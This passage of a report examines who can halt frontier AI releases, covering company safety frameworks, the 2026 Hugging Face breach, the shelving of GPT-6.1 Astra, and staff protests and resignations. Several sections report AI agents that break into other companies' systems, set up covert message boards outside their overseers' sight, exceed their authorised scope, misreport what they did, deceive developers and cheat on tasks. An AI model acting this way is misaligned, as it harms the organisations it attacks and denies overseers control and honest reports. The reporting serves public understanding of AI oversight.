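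OpenAI says explicitly that the advisory group has no ability to "filibuster". The chief executive or a delegate makes every final decision, can accept whatever risk remains, and can decide without the group's participation. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, so a member who keeps recommending delay might not be reappointed.

The board can stop a release, but its approval isn't required. Its committee reviews a decision only if it chooses to, and relies largely on reports from the executives it oversees.

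Ordinary employees have some leverage over these decisions. OpenAI records the group's recommendations and reasoning, and staff may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive. Anyone can report a suspected breach of the framework. A chief executive who overrides the group therefore risks the staff finding out, which matters because the company struggles to replace them.

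OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document from May 2026, explains how the company complies with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It covers smaller disasters, starting with single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model, which fall outside the older framework's three main categories. It refers readers to the older framework for the chain of decisions, so the advisory group has gained no new power to block a release.

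It is less clear who runs the tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided its Preparedness team's work among existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that its research leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. On either account, worrying findings about any of these three capabilities probably reach OpenAI's leadership through Jain.

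### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy created the post of responsible scaling officer, whose job is to ensure that the company follows the policy. Under the May 2025 version, staff write reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, other internal teams criticise them, and the chief executive and the officer together decide whether to go ahead. Before proceeding, they must share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer also approves decisions about training, and staff can report suspected violations to the officer anonymously.

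This is closer to stop authority than anything OpenAI gives its advisory group. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in October 2024, is one of the co-founders who together control just over half the votes on most stockholder matters. He has the standing to say no to a chief executive, but he also has a large financial interest in the company's success.

The trust's power over Anthropic is less direct. It sees the decision before the company acts and gives its views on policy changes, which the board approves. Its main leverage is that it generally elects most of the board. The trust could change how Anthropic handles its next model by replacing directors, but this would be a slow way to stop the current model.

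Google DeepMind relies on committees. When a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company's term for a danger threshold, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Under the company's February 2025 framework, a corporate governance body has to find the safety case adequate before general release. The company named three councils that might do this: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses of its models. A council can apparently hold up a release by withholding approval, but outsiders can't easily tell which council would review a given model or whether a senior executive could overrule it.

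### What the frameworks commit companies to

Researchers at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, used 65 weighted criteria to score 12 safety frameworks against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the standard alone doesn't explain the low scores.

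The gap was widest in governance, which includes decision-making, audit, board oversight and risk culture. The median score was 20%, against 75% for a company that adopted every best practice. The median score for having an executive whose job is to manage risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75% for describing such a post in detail, and only three others mentioned anything similar. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Appointing a risk executive and setting up internal audits are easier than inventing a reliable test for deception, because other industries worked out how to do both long ago.

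Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often keep discretion over the most important decisions. Many promise only that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, and it is often unclear who has the final say or a veto. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

The scores measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. A company could be careful in practice despite having a vague framework, or could ignore a detailed one. Scoring also involves judgement. Still, the written promises increasingly have legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. That gives companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to write them vaguely.

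### How OpenAI missed the warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had been misbehaving for two months, and some OpenAI employees had noticed. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that at a security conference in August, OpenAI safety researcher Eric Wallace and security engineer Michael Dalton traced the misbehavior to May 7, when the company was testing an unreleased model internally.

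Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised inside a service for storing software packages. On June 27, staff responding to a different security incident linked it to the same board. Both dates come from OpenAI's own account of the incident. Apparently nobody told the leaders responsible for safety and security about the discovery.

Staff responded locally. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a report by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up, say that OpenAI rebuilt the service and wiped the message board, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. Wiping the board was a sensible repair if the service was just badly configured. But if agents kept finding ways to communicate across tests that OpenAI meant to keep separate, the problem was the agents' behavior, and someone with authority over the tests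 needed to know.

The main attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents were trying to complete cybersecurity tests, and no human directed the individual steps. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. An internal research model was the main driver of the Hugging Face intrusion, alongside a model called GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test, another model exploited access material that earlier agents had left behind and nobody had fully cleaned up.

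OpenAI then learned about its own breach largely from the victim. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a summary by a software developer, gives the sequence:

- On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch to ask about the effects, unaware that the agents were its own.
- On July 19, OpenAI identified the attack on its package service, connected it to the cybersecurity tests, and began cancelling the stolen credentials.
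- On July 20, it asked Hugging Face for help in cancelling some Hugging Face credentials that had turned up in the investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Only then did OpenAI realise that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

OpenAI publicly took responsibility on July 21. The company had needed 54 days after the message board was first seen to investigate it and understand its purpose.

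The warning traveled slowly partly because no automatic alarm went off. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the research model because it had underestimated what the model could do, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, calls this the awkward part of the story. A company that bases its monitoring on estimates of a model's abilities will watch least closely when the estimate is too low, which is when it most needs the warning.

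Without an alarm, the company depended on people noticing something odd and telling the right person. OpenAI's governance framework lists "employee escalation" among the ways the company detects safety incidents, and describes how to judge an incident's severity and notify the appropriate teams. But an employee has to recognise a safety incident before reporting one. Unauthorised network traffic looks like an ordinary security problem, and a message board inside a package service looks like a curiosity. Each group seems to have seen only one part of the incident, and nobody was responsible for combining their observations.

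The release procedure couldn't easily have caught the problem either, since it is designed mainly for models that customers or many employees are about to use. OpenAI's main framework covers some purely internal agents and allows the company to review a model during development, but only if it already expects severe risks. These agents caused the damage while OpenAI was still testing what they could do.

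### What OpenAI changed, and what Anthropic found

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts in August and moved resources to safety. The company stopped about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training in which a model improves by trial and error) on models it was preparing for release, and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the breach as a reason for concern, along with early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

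The new monitoring checks every token (a word or fragment of a word) that a model processes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin reports that it adds about 20% to the computing power needed, so a training run that would have taken ten weeks takes about twelve on the same hardware. OpenAI now requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is perhaps the most convincing of the changes, because it uses computing power, the resource the company has least to spare.

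On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce written safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, the research model would have needed a written argument for its safety before the incident, and someone would have had to explain why its monitoring was off. However, OpenAI was still drafting the framework and described full safety cases as an aspiration.

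After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own evaluations for similar incidents. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment run by another company and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. These incidents were serious for the organisations affected, but at about one transcript in 35,000, they were too rare for staff to find by reading samples.

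Anthropic deserves credit for searching and for disclosing what it found. But the evidence was already in its own records, and it searched them only after a rival's public embarrassment prompted it to. The later discovery of a fourth case suggests that even a deliberate search can miss cases. Evaluation staff need to check how a model behaved during a test as well as whether it passed, since a model can pass by breaking into someone else's computer.

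### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI released it that month as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards. The company planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to power ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex.

GPT-6.1 was never released. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within the scope its user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. The two failings are worse together, because a user who is told that an agent exceeded its instructions has a chance to undo the damage, while an agent that hides what it did may carry on.

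Jain spoke for the decision in a statement quoted in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026). She described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a model meets an obstacle. Customers want an agent that keeps trying when something goes wrong, and developers train for that persistence, but it can also lead an agent to treat a restriction as another obstacle to get around. No balance between the two is obviously correct, so somebody has to judge how much persistence to give up to keep an agent within scope. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final judgement, regardless of who announces it.

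The decision hurt OpenAI. News of it broke the day before DevDay, the company's annual event for software developers, which OpenAI had to hold without its newest model. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He doubts the cynical explanation that OpenAI was advertising how powerful its models are, because investors had recently been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

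OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 with a model that had problems of its own. On the day the news broke, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive developers. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but the institute's Robert Kirk still found the behaviour concerning, partly because the model attacked targets it had described as real. Checking whether a new model is worse than the last one helps guard against backsliding, but it doesn't show whether the last one was safe enough.

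OpenAI said it would keep the same base model and work on the failings through further training. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. In December, the security company Gray Swan published tests of how often AI agents cheat on tasks, and GPT-6.2 had the lowest rate among the models compared, cheating in 0.8% of runs. This is consistent with the delay having helped, but knowing how much would require a score for GPT-6.1 on the same tests.

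GPT-6.1 is the best available example of safety research changing a major commercial decision. The company gave up a launch because researchers got bad test results. But the head of safety and the top executives seem to have agreed, so the case shows little about what would have happened if they had disagreed.

### Ways the process can fail

The most basic weakness is that the people who best understand the evidence can usually only advise. OpenAI even asks its advisory group to recommend measures that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is a reasonable guard against needless bureaucracy, but it also means that a member who wants to hold a release has to explain why a milder measure would not be enough.

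Frequent releases also leave less time for testing. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025, it said it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep pace, with occasional deeper investigations to check those tests. If a model stays below the preset scores, the advisory group can clear it without a deeper investigation. This works as long as the automated tests measure the right things, but tests that staff wrote for earlier dangers may miss new ones. In the same revision, OpenAI gave less priority to safety drills and more to continuous attempts to break its own safeguards.

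Frequent releases also affect the written record. Under the governance framework, OpenAI checks at least every six months whether the public report on its most capable models needs updating, but it can skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This exception spares staff from spending weeks documenting a model that is about to become obsolete, but the faster a company releases models, the more often it can use the exception. The people writing the reports have also been under strain. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October.

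A company can also change the rules. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews changes to the main framework and makes a recommendation, and then leadership decides, as with a release. In April 2025 the company stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under the framework and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a lower tier. It gave reasons for both changes, arguing, for instance, that persuasion needed society-wide solutions and that other company policies already covered it.

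The same version allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions would prevent a sudden collapse of standards, but not a gradual decline in which each company stays slightly more protective than the worst of its competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn of such a decline because several companies measure risk relative to their rivals.

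In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an unconditional promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, arguing that pausing alone while others raced ahead would not make the world safer. That may well be right, but rivals were always likely to keep going, and a promise to pause means little unless it holds when pausing would hurt the company.

The strictest rule in OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development when a model reaches the Critical cybersecurity threshold, until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold, but when it announced a rewrite in August 2026, it already thought Astra might have done so. The pause in training shows that the threshold had some effect. But OpenAI decided when Astra had reached the threshold, what safeguards would be enough, and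 when it had them. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on how strictly OpenAI judges its own safeguards.

Safety frameworks clearly need some rewriting. According to Constantin, most of OpenAI's framework dates from December 2023, when nobody had agents like those of 2026, and a company that kept every rule from then would be guarding against the wrong things. But outsiders have difficulty telling whether a change strengthens a framework or weakens it. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish a log of changes with the reasons for each. OpenAI has promised to do this for its governance framework within 30 days of a material update.

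### The case for leaving decisions to insiders

The companies reply that only insiders have the information and speed to make these decisions well. OpenAI's staff could run the tests on GPT-6.1 before anyone outside could buy access to it. They know which results are reliable and which come from a badly designed test. A regulator would need months to learn as much, and by then the company might have replaced the model. Some in the industry therefore want companies to get the engineering right internally while independent evaluators question them, much as financial auditors do. Rosenbacke and colleagues agree, but also want someone to have the power to call a halt.

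The Hugging Face incident weakens the claim about information. OpenAI had the logs, the models and the staff, but Hugging Face detected the attack and cancelled its stolen credentials before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Insiders have access to better information, but it may not reach whoever is deciding, and insiders may also keep it to themselves. When OpenAI's agents got into Australian government medical data, the company seemingly took weeks to tell officials, according to Jackson. Jackson concludes that no private company should decide whether such models are safe to release.

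The claim about speed is stronger for some decisions than for others. When AI agents are breaking into another company's servers, someone nearby must be able to shut them down in minutes, and no outside body could act that fast. By contrast, delaying a release another month for more tests costs the company money and may let competitors catch up, but it rarely creates an emergency. The need for speed is therefore a good argument for letting more insiders stop things, including the engineers who first notice something odd, but a much weaker one for letting the chief executive alone decide to go ahead.

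The US government has so far worked through the companies' own structures. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies must set up their teams before they know what standards those teams will have to meet. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already employ many safety researchers, so the deadline will probably change little for them unless the standards also give those researchers the authority to stop something.

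## Petitions, refusals and resignations by AI company staff

AI researchers who have no authority to stop a project can still refuse to work on it, which gives them leverage because companies need their expertise to train frontier models. Staff have used this leverage through petitions, threats to leave and resignations. These actions have sometimes reversed a company's decision within days, and at other times have had no effect visible to outsiders.

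### Why companies fear losing staff

A company has reason to listen to employees it would struggle to replace. Few people have trained a frontier model, and when one of them leaves, the company loses months recruiting a replacement and teaching them how its systems work. The person who left may also take know-how to a rival. A public departure also damages the company's reputation, which matters most when it needs investors' confidence, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026 while they prepared to sell shares to the public.

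A petition alone does a company little harm and matters mainly as a sign of how many staff might leave. Executives have to weigh the likely departures against what the company would lose by giving in, so staff do best when they can credibly threaten to leave and the company would lose little by meeting their demand.

### Project Maven

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, and several resigned. Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse footage from surveillance drones, partly to help select targets. Management resisted at first and then chose not to renew the contract. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the protest made Google wary of defence work in general. The company also published AI principles promising not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance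 that violated internationally accepted norms.

The employees got what they wanted from Google, but Amazon and Microsoft took over the analysis of drone footage for the Pentagon, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. Staff at one supplier can restrain a customer only if the other suppliers also refuse, or do the work much worse. Google also removed its promise from its public principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, and the employees who had won it had no contract to hold the company to.

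### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. The board ran the non-profit that controlled the company, and its formal duty was to humanity, not to investors. Within a few days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had offered them all jobs. Altman returned five days after his removal, following what Fortune (2025) describes as pressure from employees and investors. Most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

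The staff's threat to leave was highly credible. Over 90% of them had signed, they could move to another employer together, and their departure would have left OpenAI with little besides its computers and its name.

The signers also had money at stake. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he came back. Employees had other reasons to sign. The board had barely explained itself, many people feared that the company would collapse, and being one of the few who refused can't have been comfortable. Outsiders can't tell how much the money influenced them, but employees about to sell shares were not neutral judges of whether the board was right.

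Staff power can therefore work against oversight as well as for it. The directors had a real form of stop authority because they could remove the person who made the final decisions, but employees made it useless in less than a week. The employees may have corrected a mistake, since a law firm that reviewed the episode concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. But the staff acted long before anyone finished a review, and they would have had the same power if the directors had been right. A board that wants to dismiss a popular chief executive now has to persuade the workforce first. Anthropic's share structure formalizes a similar power, if Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

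### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic agreed to most of the department's requests but refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously applied only to foreign companies. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

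While the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI, staff at both companies published an open letter, *We will not be divided*, to try to stop their employers from accepting what Anthropic had refused. The signers thought the Pentagon was playing on each company's fear that the others would give in, and argued: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." A company has less reason to give in if it expects its rivals to hold out, and the organisers hoped to make that expectation reasonable by listing names from both workforces together.

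The letter had just over 200 signatures in its first days. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) compared this with the size of the companies: Google's parent employed nearly 200,000 people and OpenAI probably fewer than 10,000. The total later rose to nearly 900, about 0.4% of the combined workforce. The share was probably much higher among the people who build the models. The Decoder reports that more than 100 Google AI employees sent a separate letter to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits. Even so, neither company faced anything like the near-total walkout that OpenAI's board had faced in 2023.

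OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation. Other employees objected, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman later apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. This is the clearest concession in the dispute, although customers may have done as much as staff to win it.

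When news leaked in April that Google was close to letting the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", nearly 600 employees signed a protest letter, and the number later reached about a thousand. Google signed the agreement anyway, and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement. The contract says Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said Google would have to remove technical safeguards that prevented a lawful use the government wanted. He thought OpenAI's contract seemed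 to give a firmer guarantee against some kinds of surveillance, though OpenAI had published only part of it.

More than 30 OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, including Dean, also filed an amicus brief (advice to a court from someone who isn't a party to the case) hours after Anthropic sued the government in March. They signed in a personal capacity and warned that punishing a leading American company would damage the country's AI industry. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic. She warned that treating a company as an adversary for speaking out about safety could "chill open deliberation" among the people "best positioned to understand AI technology".

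Many others also filed briefs, so the result can't be credited to the staff alone. PPC Land (2026) lists briefs from groups including Microsoft, civil liberties groups, a federal employees' union and Catholic theologians, and describes the one from retired military officers as carrying particular weight. The victory was also incomplete. Lin permanently struck down one designation in August, but in September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority considered the designation reasonable because Anthropic's restrictions might cause military operations to fail.

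Staff at Google had lost leverage since Maven. A former employee who resigned over that project told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers, and that companies now hope AI will replace some of their engineers. Google had also shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the Maven protests, which made it harder for staff to organise. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know the Pentagon contract existed.

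Giving in to the protesters had also become far more expensive. In 2018 Google had to give up one project, but in 2026 a refusal could have brought it the same treatment as Anthropic, which says it lost billions of dollars in business as a result. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms. The higher cost probably mattered more than the mailing lists. The protesters were still hard to replace, but few had said they would leave, and Google could reasonably guess that most would stay.

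### Organising a union at Google DeepMind

Some employees have turned to unions as a more durable option than petitions. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union. They objected to Google dropping its promise on weapons and selling AI and cloud services to Israel's defence ministry.

A petition ends once management answers it, but a union keeps its members, officers and money from one dispute to the next. An employer that recognises a union has to negotiate with it. Union organisers also don't depend on the company's mailing lists to reach people.

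British law gives unions much less help in opposing military work, the issue that brought these employees together. A union that obtains recognition through the legal procedure gains the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but not over which customers the company serves. The law protects strikes only when the dispute is mainly about employment matters, so a strike purely against a military contract would be risky. A union might have more success asking for each employee to have the right to decline military work, since that concerns their own job. Such a right would protect people's consciences, but it might not stop the project, because Google could give the work to someone willing. The organising of 2025 did not prevent the Pentagon agreement a year later.

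### Resignations over safety

Researchers can resign in protest without organising colleagues, and safety researchers at OpenAI had done so well before 2026. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike quit the Superalignment team they had led together, which worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who also left that year, told Fortune (2024) that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of human-level AI met a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what was fit to publish. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team after its leaders left and spread the work among other groups.

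Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (superintelligence is AI much smarter than any human). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The announcement soon had over 115 million views, though a view may be only a glance while scrolling.

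Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he quit. The company's employees have to stay six months before any of their shares vest, and he left two months short of that, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up" Anthropic's valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI, which he had criticised just as harshly. The sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but not that he was right.

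Coxon had not witnessed a particular scandal either, and he told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners in overseeing its models. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. His testimony is therefore useful mainly as evidence of what the people around him believed, and they could confirm or deny it.

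Two Anthropic employees confirmed much of Coxon's account within a day or so. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work (alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct about what staff believe, and estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who heads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that employees' concern rises with their seniority. In his view, commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors explain why companies carry on regardless, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

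Hubinger and Marks made Coxon much harder to dismiss. A company can usually suggest that an employee who leaves was bitter or too junior to understand, and Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. It can hardly say that about two team leaders it still employs. Hubinger and Marks also showed that staff can speak this bluntly and keep their jobs, at least at Anthropic. More than 1,300 staff at several companies had already signed the Pacing the Frontier statement in July. But Hubinger and Marks were responding to Coxon, and it seems unlikely that their posts would have had the same audience if he had stayed in his job and said nothing.

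### Whether Coxon's resignation moved the Senate

Two days after the story broke, LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that three senators were working on a bipartisan AI safety bill "motivated largely by" the resignation, attributing the claim to Semafor's sources. The Semafor article, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), makes a weaker claim. Gold wrote that the warnings had "jolted awake" some lawmakers, and described the bill by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune as already in the works.

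The dates also count against the stronger version. Klobuchar announced on July 30 that she and Thune would advance a bill on AI risks immediately after the August recess, as Whitford (2026) reported in *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*. Her announcement came nine days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach and more than a month before Coxon resigned. Cruz said the bill would deal with catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, which were not Coxon's main worry.

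Coxon's resignation more plausibly added urgency to an existing effort. Representative Ted Lieu responded to the resignation by repeating his call for federal law to require a "kill switch" for AI systems. OpenAI told Congress the same week that the window for AI policy was open "for now", though it cited its own models and research as the reason.

Coxon could help put AI at the top of senators' agenda for a week, but Anthropic, his former employer, was negotiating over what the bill would contain. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, relaying Punchbowl News, reports that disagreements with Anthropic put the senators' agreement on hold. The company wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to obtain injunctions.

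### Joe Benton and David Robinson

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's posts spread, to join the non-profit evaluator METR. He had planned to explain his departure later, but wrote *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) sooner because of Coxon. He shares Coxon's fear of self-improving AI but is more specific about the remedy. Benton thinks that holding AI progress at its current pace could be a success, and that engineers can build the technical means to do it. Companies lack the legal protection to restrain themselves jointly, because doing so might break competition law, and governments lack the political will.

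He doubts that this will can form "while the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies". He argues that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He therefore wants stricter reporting of incidents and near-misses, safety frameworks that meet a minimum standard, and independent assessments of whether companies keep to them. At METR he can keep using what he knows about testing models, but he gives up the ordinary access of an employee.

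David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026, he argued that OpenAI's "culture is broken". The company releases a product, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson accepted that OpenAI had thrived on this method, but thought it "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) adds that he wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant, and thought the rush from launch to launch left too little room for care.

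OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. This is true, but Robinson's point was that the improvements come after the failures. The company's August pause in training fits his description because it followed the Hugging Face breach. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, days before the essay appeared, fits less well because OpenAI acted before any customer had used the model. Robinson is well placed to judge whether this was an exception because he saw a dozen launches from the inside, whereas Coxon had only four months at Anthropic to draw on.

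### The argument over staying or leaving

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, turned these individual choices into general advice in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He addressed it to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. Bengio admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing research he loved, and he suspects that people inside the companies are doing the same. He quotes Coxon's account of colleagues who accept that the race is happening and try to make their own small part of it as safe as they can.

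Bengio argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claim that each company must get ahead of less responsible rivals, arguing that none of them is prepared to build such systems safely. He also offers researchers an alternative employer in LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. Bengio is therefore recruiting, which may influence his argument, but his call for researchers to leave would be much weaker if there were no jobs outside the companies.

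He grants that insiders have far more information and resources, which is the main argument for staying. Lawfare made the case at greater length after the departures of 2024. It argued that a researcher worried about AI could hardly find a better place to work than OpenAI, which had the best systems to study, talented colleagues and immense resources. Staff there would also be among the first to know if a truly dangerous system arrived. Lawfare concluded that because leaving meant giving up so much, everyone else should be alarmed that worried people left anyway.

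Staff who stay can also influence decisions they would have no part in as outsiders. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 because employees ran tests on it and accurately reported the bad results. But Turner stayed at Google and argued against the Pentagon contract for two months without success.

Benton describes former colleagues who feel trapped because they may take part in enormous harm if they continue, but "less conscientious people" will take their place if they stop. The economist Albert Hirschman described a similar problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so it loses the members who would have complained loudest. A safety team that loses its most worried members may become easier to overrule.

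### Putting the choice as a sum

A simple sum makes it easier to see where people disagree. Take a safety researcher who has to choose between leaving and staying:

Net value of leaving = O + S − L

O is the value of the work she would do outside the company. S is the extra effect of the public signal she sends by resigning. L is what the world loses when a replacement does her job at the company. If that job is worth J when she does it, and her replaceability r is the share of J that her replacement would achieve, then L = (1 − r) × J.

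Suppose a researcher tests models for dangerous capabilities at an AI company. To use invented numbers, her work there is worth 100, and if she resigned, she would expect her work outside the company to be worth 40 and her public explanation of why she left to be worth 10.

| | A like-minded colleague takes over | A more compliant tester takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Outside work (O) | 40 | 40 |
| Public signal (S) | 10 | 10 |
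| Share of the job the replacement achieves (r) | 80% | 30% |
| Loss inside the company (L) | 20 | 70 |
| Net value of leaving | +30 | −20 |

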